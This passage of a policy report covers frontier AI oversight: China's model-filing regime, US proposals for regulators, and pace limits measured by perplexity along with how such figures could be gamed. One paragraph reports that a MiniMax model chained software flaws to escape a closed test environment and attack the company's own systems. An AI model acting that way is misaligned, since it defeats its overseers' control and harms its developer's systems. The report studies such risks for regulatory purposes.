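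Enforcement has a similar focus. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the CAC acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed more than six million pieces of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the increase in enforcement to labelling requirements and sector-specific rules.

### Towards frontier risks

Chinese authorities have started to discuss more extreme dangers, mostly in documents that don't bind companies. The second version of the government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to the risks it covers. The framework isn't binding, though it might foreshadow technical standards (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that a third version in September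 2026 extended to agents and open-source models.

The binding rules have changed less. The newsletter AI Safety in China found that a new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law created no new legal requirements, and that guidelines for AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly. It also reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

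In 2026, TC260, the committee responsible for the filing standard, set up a working group on AI safety, and a state-backed testing institution added frontier risks to its benchmark (AI Safety in China covers both). A report on agents then proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. In November, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) summarised reports that officials were preparing broad standards aimed partly at AI escaping human control. The reports gave no timetable.

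Companies may now be ahead of the rules. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reported on 8 December that MiniMax's new model, M4, could chain software flaws to escape a closed test environment and attack the company's own systems. MiniMax restricted some of the model's abilities in the public version. DeepSeek had published a policy on systemic risks the week before. M4's answers to the filing standard's 2,000 questions would not have revealed what MiniMax found.

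*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) is more hopeful, arguing that the existing assessments and monitoring could be extended to more severe threats. The legal part looks fairly easy, since the CAC already sees public models before launch and can hold them back. The agency would still need people who can test for hacking or biological risks.

### Who does the checking

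The number of people who review filings, their budget and their computing power are not public. The best evidence about their workload comes from a lawyer who told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering thorough checks only for high-risk models. Since then the number of approved services has risen more than sixfold. In September and October 2026, the CAC accepted 133 filings, more than two a day. Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can fully verify such detailed submissions.

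The CAC can draw on technical organisations. The standard's drafters included the national computer emergency response centre, a state electronics standards institute, a research institute of the police ministry and several leading universities. These bodies have expertise, but their role in drafting doesn't show that any of them tests models for the filing system. China also has a counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, but it has no publicly known role in filing.

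Companies including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax also helped write the standard. Their engineers know what a test can measure, so a standard written without them might have been unworkable. The companies also had an interest in pass marks that their own models could meet.

### A method to copy, or a matter of discretion

Other governments could copy much of this by delegating narrow powers to an agency, having it write a short rule for one technology and letting it correct the rule within months. Collingridge's advice to prefer reversible decisions supports this approach. A narrow rule also limits the damage from a mistake, because a bad clause about chatbots doesn't affect the rules for hospital software. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Briefly, describes China's approach as ad hoc and iterative and contrasts it with the EU's single law.

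The less attractive reason for the speed is that officials can act before companies know from the law what to expect. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the rounds of consultation and testing in the large-model track. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said "practice started first" and formal law might follow. Whether a service must file depends on whether it has "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization", but the rules don't define either term.

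Scholars have disagreed about whether the system is a form of licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who described it as simple registration, while Sheehan wrote that officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Later evidence supports Sheehan's account, and Pi and colleagues call the system pre-market approval. Like the US intervention of June 2026, the system relies on official discretion, but China applies it routinely.

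There is little outside scrutiny. The CAC does not publish the technical files or its reasons for holding up a model. CSET (2025) reports that the standards body has also become less transparent and often delays publication. Local governments also have a stake in successful filings, and Shenzhen offers companies up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes guidance from the Supreme People's Court on liability for AI, but that guidance concerns who is responsible after harm has occurred.

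A government could, to some extent, adopt China's drafting method without giving regulators as much discretion. Short rules and quick revisions don't require secret tests or undefined terms, and a government could publish its criteria, set a deadline for decisions and allow appeals. These safeguards would slow regulators somewhat, mostly in individual cases. The CAC's head start from years of policing online content would be harder to copy. Officials already knew which topics they wanted to control and could turn them into keywords and test questions within months. No government has a comparable list for loss of control, and China's own standards on the subject are still in preparation.

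Provisional rules also become permanent in effect unless somebody revises them. The interim measures of 2023 have no expiry date and are now in their fourth year.

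## Proposals to close the gap

Most of the detailed proposals for better oversight come from the United States, where most of the leading developers are based but no law lets a public body insist on testing their models before release. In 2026, companies, politicians and researchers proposed an industry-funded regulator, a new public authority, ways to bring more expertise into government, and limits on the pace of development. Each would ease some shortages more than others.

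| Proposal | Information | Staff | Infrastructure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-funded body | Access to models before release | Could pay more than the civil service | Developers' fees would cover it | Quick to set up, but needs a law to compel anyone |
| Public authority | A legal right to models and documents | Depends on public budgets and pay | Could use secure government sites | Slow to set up, quicker afterwards |
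| Moving expertise | Better questions, but no new access | More specialists, some of them temporary | Needs computing power for AI tools | Could start within months |
| Limits on pace | Regular figures from each developer | Adds work for whoever checks them | Needs secure access to unreleased models | Gives every regulator longer |

### An industry-funded body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that regulates US securities brokers. Brokers that deal with the public must join and pay fees based on their revenue, registered staff and trading. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and disciplines those that break the rules.

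The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress as well as standards written by the industry.

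Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the new body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in private that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Within three days of the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

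Money would be the easiest problem for such a body to solve. The Institute for Progress thinks a fully equipped CAISI would need $84 million a year. Split among the five companies with CAISI agreements, that is about $17 million each. A private body could also ignore federal pay scales. But a review before release would miss models that a company uses only internally, including the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

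The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published on 23 July, sets out the choices that would decide whether the regulator worked. Two of the paper's three writers had held senior AI posts at the NSA and NIST. The three writers note that FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry members on its board, but that the public members' interests can shift over time. They also want guaranteed access to models, because companies now grant it one release at a time under non-disclosure agreements.

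Security would be harder for an AI body than for FINRA, whose inspections have never produced information that was a national-security asset. A tester with early access to every developer's models would be an obvious target for spies. Letting intelligence agencies take over the sensitive work could cost the body its independence, but avoiding that work might leave the most serious dangers unexamined. Allies would probably also be reluctant to let an American body funded by American companies set international standards.

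Their main recommendation is to separate three jobs that a single organisation might otherwise do together:

- writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", using no money from AI companies
- building shared testing tools, which the companies could fund through an engineering body such as MLCommons
- evaluating the models

The most serious objection to the idea is funding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies that issued bonds also paid the agencies that rated them, which gave the agencies a reason to rate generously. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, finds "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with SEC oversight. It expects an AI version without oversight from an agency like the SEC to be weaker still.

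Funding the specifications separately answers part of this objection, because developers could then pay for the testing tools without paying the people who decide what counts as a pass. Developers might still influence the results indirectly, because a body with little money of its own would tend to run the tests that the shared tools made cheap. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the former Treasury official Graham Steele, who argues that self-regulation can be a small part of a broader framework but cannot replace one. On that view, an AI version of FINRA would need an AI version of the SEC, which Congress would have to create.

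### A permanent public authority

In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed an AI Safety Board. Schatz wants Congress to set safety rules before something "horrifying" happens, according to Grube's *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (2026).

A bill Warner had introduced in July shows one way such a board might work. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST and a public register of frontier models. Developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights and details of how it runs at least 21 days before putting it on the market. A company that did not comply would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available.

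These powers are much stronger than CAISI's. After ten days at the minimum rate, the fine would equal the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53, and after a year it would reach $36.5 million. With the weights, the NSA could run tests that are impossible through an API, including classified ones. The 21-day period is about as long as CAISI took to evaluate GLM-5.2, so the government could finish an ordinary assessment but not a long trial with human volunteers.

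The bill also avoids a fixed compute threshold. The text from Senator Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health and safety. This could cover a small model that is good at hacking, or one that becomes dangerous once somebody removes its safeguards. But a developer may not know whether its model qualifies until after extensive testing. Like the FINRA plan, the bill would miss models that a company never releases.

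Ramzanali and Lenhart argue for a new expert agency with a wider remit. They compare technology policy to a computer program full of "technical debt", hasty fixes that save time at first but make each later change harder. A government builds up similar "regulatory debt", they argue, when it stretches old laws to cover new industries. The export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June are a good example.

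The proposed agency would enforce safety testing and transparency, and also promote competition and protect personal data. AI companies depend on cloud computing, search engines, app stores and data brokers, so rules for a few frontier developers would leave many related problems unaddressed. This argument has some merit, because a developer that owns its own data centres and controls how customers find its products has advantages that safety tests would not detect.

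The strongest argument against a new agency is that it would arrive too late. The EU took more than five years to turn a proposal into enforceable powers, and then had trouble filling posts. Adding competition and data protection to the agency's remit would also give more companies a reason to oppose the bill, which could delay the safety tests that most urgently need a legal basis.

Supporters can reply that most of the delay happens only once. The US Commerce Department and China's internet regulator both acted quickly in part because legislators had already given them broad powers. An agency that existed before the next emergency could use rules that companies already knew, and publish its reasons. Congress could also start by giving CAISI a few powers over frontier models and add other subjects later. Starting with CAISI seems better because it already has evaluators and testing agreements,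 which a new agency would have to build.

Congress has several competing plans:

- Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.
- A House draft would make developers report accidents to CAISI and undergo audits by private organisations that CAISI licensed, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Violations would cost $1 million each.
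- A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

Licensed auditors could expand the supply of testers faster than public hiring alone, and Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. But the auditors would recruit from the same small group of specialists as everyone else, and CAISI would need people who could judge the auditors' work. Some in the industry have objected to what they call an "aggressive auditing regime".

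Supporters of regulation may be more divided over overriding state laws than over any technical question. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause signed a letter asking the Senate for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. They also wanted states to keep the right to go further. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports, citing sources, that only a bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune had a realistic chance before 2027. None of these plans had become law by early December.

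### Bringing expertise into government

A regulator can also become more capable without new legal powers. It can pay staff more, borrow specialists from companies and universities (secondment), or use AI to help its existing staff get more done. None of these would give it access to secret documents, but each could help it work out which documents to request.

The usual worry is regulatory capture. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, describes three ways it happens. Companies can offer officials money or future jobs. Officials can come to see the people they regulate as members of their own group, or defer to them because of their status. Companies can also overwhelm officials with complicated evidence, or show them only the evidence that helps the company's case.

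Dependence on companies for information is probably the most dangerous form of regulatory capture for frontier AI, because it requires no corruption or friendship. An honest official who sees only the tests a company chose can still reach the conclusion the company wanted. An understaffed regulator is especially vulnerable because it cannot run its own tests. Hiring outside specialists can therefore reduce capture, although it can also cause it.

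Higher pay has the clearest support from the AI cases. AISI pays well above civil-service rates and has recruited far more specialists than the AI Office's safety unit, although pay was not its only advantage. This suggests that governments can attract good people without matching the companies' highest salaries.

The source of a regulator's funding also matters. Drug companies pay fees that fund much of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review work. Von Knebel notes that approvals became faster as the agency came to depend on these fees, but safety withdrawals after approval also increased. The fees may not be the cause, since other changes could have contributed. An AI regulator that used developers' fees to hire testers would need to ensure that its success was not measured mainly by how quickly it granted approvals.

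Secondments from AI companies could bring in people with recent experience of frontier models, which is hard to get elsewhere. Britain lends private-sector specialists to government departments. Singapore also sends civil servants to private companies temporarily. Canada plans to bring 50 outside leaders into its public service through an exchange programme.

Evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of a job in industry makes regulators lenient. Some studies find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, perhaps because toughness shows that they know the subject. This gives officials a reason to learn their jobs well. But commissioners who later went to work in industry became more supportive of it in their final year in office. Barring officials from industry jobs for a year or two after they leave would reduce the temptation to favor future employers, but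 it could also deter the specialists whom regulators most need.

A regulator could reduce the risk by keeping secondees away from decisions about their own employers and by choosing more of them from universities and non-profits. It would also have to retain their knowledge after they leave. If a secondee builds a test that nobody else understands, the regulator remains as dependent on outside expertise as before. Two permanent officials could work alongside each secondee, although a unit of 40 people might struggle to spare them.

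An AI regulator would need enough skill of its own to spot-check what companies do, because relying too heavily on their expertise can be dangerous. Boeing, for example, won the right from the US Federal Aviation Administration to certify much of its own work. Von Knebel argues that this contributed to the 737 MAX disasters because critical problems went undetected.

AI tools might give a small staff more time for difficult judgments. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier* proposes that agencies use AI agents for a first assessment of applications against the rules and leave those judgments to people. It also recommends that lawyers and AI engineers work together to test how reliably a model interprets legal duties. Both writers work for Norm Ai, which sells AI tools for legal and compliance work, so they have a commercial interest in the proposal.

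The proposal suits some of the work of the AI Office and California's officials. The Midas Project found apparent violations of SB 53 by comparing OpenAI's promises with its published reports. A language model could make similar comparisons for every developer on the day a report came out, and an official could then check its findings. METR's staff found AI models much less useful for designing new tests.

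The FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025. The following month, CNN reported employees' complaints that the tool had made up studies. Models have improved greatly since then, but a regulator still has to verify anything it intends to use in a legal case.

A more lasting problem is that regulators would depend on the companies they supervise for the best AI tools. Those companies could learn from an official's questions what the regulator suspected. A regulator could avoid this by running an open model on its own computers, though that model would be somewhat weaker. If AI helps a regulator read faster, companies might also use AI to send it much longer documents. The regulator would then need to set page limits and ask for data in a fixed format.

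### Limiting the pace of development

The proposals above try to make regulators faster or better informed, but another approach is to slow developers down. On 4 September, state legislators behind the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois asked companies to agree on an independently verified pace of development, according to Capitol Releases' *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a joint slowdown the same month. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that nobody had yet settled how to measure the pace.

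OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a measure on 22 November. Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a wider proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises its two principles. First, limits on how far AI may exceed human ability could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Second, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

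Perplexity is another way of expressing the pretraining loss that developers watch while they train a model:

perplexity = e^loss

Perplexity is the number of equally likely options a model is in effect choosing between when it predicts the next token. Perfect prediction would have a perplexity of 1, and a fair coin has a perplexity of 2. OpenAI's models went from about 2.7 (GPT-3.5) to about 2.1, the level at which the breakthroughs in mathematics began. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at about 2.0, a loss of 0.70 to 0.68. Small changes in perplexity can therefore accompany large changes in what models can do.

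The measure has some advantages over a compute threshold. It reflects better training methods as well as more computing power, and a company knows the result before it turns the model into a product. A METR staff member quoted by thezvi doubted it was exactly the right measure but thought it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the discussion and published Anthropic's loss curve, but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. If an agreement limited only pretraining, developers would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning instead. Kaplan warned that this "may be a more dangerous path", as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports. Developers could also use the wait to find better ways to train, as Lorica notes, and move ahead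 quickly once the limit loosened.

A limit on perplexity might still slow progress considerably. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied models whose weights anyone can download. At the same perplexity, their capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the leading open models, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. Suppose the same proportion applied to METR's time horizons, which double every 3.6 months:

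yearly growth = 2^(12 × 0.52 / 3.6) ≈ 3.3 times

Without the limit, horizons would grow about 10-fold a year, compared with 2.2- to 5.7-fold with it, using the ends of Ivanov's interval. The limit would help regulators a great deal, because horizons would grow about 11-fold instead of 100-fold during a two-year rule-making process. But Ivanov doubts that the result would apply to the leading closed models once companies put all their effort into the other stages of training, so the benefit could be much smaller.

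### Who would check the figures

The OpenAI essay of 30 November does not specify who would verify a company's figures, where the first limit should be, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Each developer currently measures loss on its own private code, so 0.75 at OpenAI and 0.75 at Anthropic may mean quite different things.

Such figures are also easy to manipulate. A company that wants to stay on the permitted side of a limit needs its loss to look high, and the choice of tokens can do that. Suppose a model has a total loss of 700,000 on a test file. If its software divides the file into one million tokens, the average loss is 0.70. If another version divides the same file into 800,000 longer tokens and predicts the file equally well, the average is:

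700,000 / 800,000 = 0.875

The second version would appear far behind the first, though it predicts the text equally well. Dividing the total by the number of characters would prevent this trick. A company could still choose test code unlike its training data, or leave certain material out of pretraining and teach it to the model later.

A public tester such as CAISI or AISI could solve part of the problem by keeping a collection of text secret, obtaining the model's probability for each token and calculating the loss itself. The calculation is simple and would need few staff. Confirming that the company had supplied the right model would be harder, because the test applies to an unfinished version that customers never use. The testers would need training records or someone inside the company to confirm this.

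According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan suggested using both independent testers and evaluators who work inside the companies, and thought that scrutiny by regulators might deter cheating. The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had made a similar suggestion about embedded experts on the day OpenAI published its essay. But few people have the skills for this work, and METR's experience with redactions suggests that companies would resist publishing their findings.

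*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes checking how companies use their computing power. Each company would log its workloads, and auditors would work out how much computing power went to making models more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, while more than half of the company's computing power goes to customers. The method would cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Dean and Larsen accept that companies could deceive a basic version, but estimate that stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Auditors would have to decide whether thousands of experiments counted as capability research, so the method would need far more specialists than a perplexity test.

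Competition makes outside checks especially important. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and argues that shared rules would stop careful companies from falling behind. The same competitive pressure gives every signatory a reason to cheat if it suspects its rivals are cheating. An agreement among competitors to hold back products could also raise antitrust questions, which is another reason to involve the government.

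Existing law could make this kind of promise partly enforceable. If OpenAI wrote a perplexity limit into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California's Attorney General could probably sue the company for crossing it. But the maximum penalty of $1 million would be tiny compared with the cost of delaying a major model.
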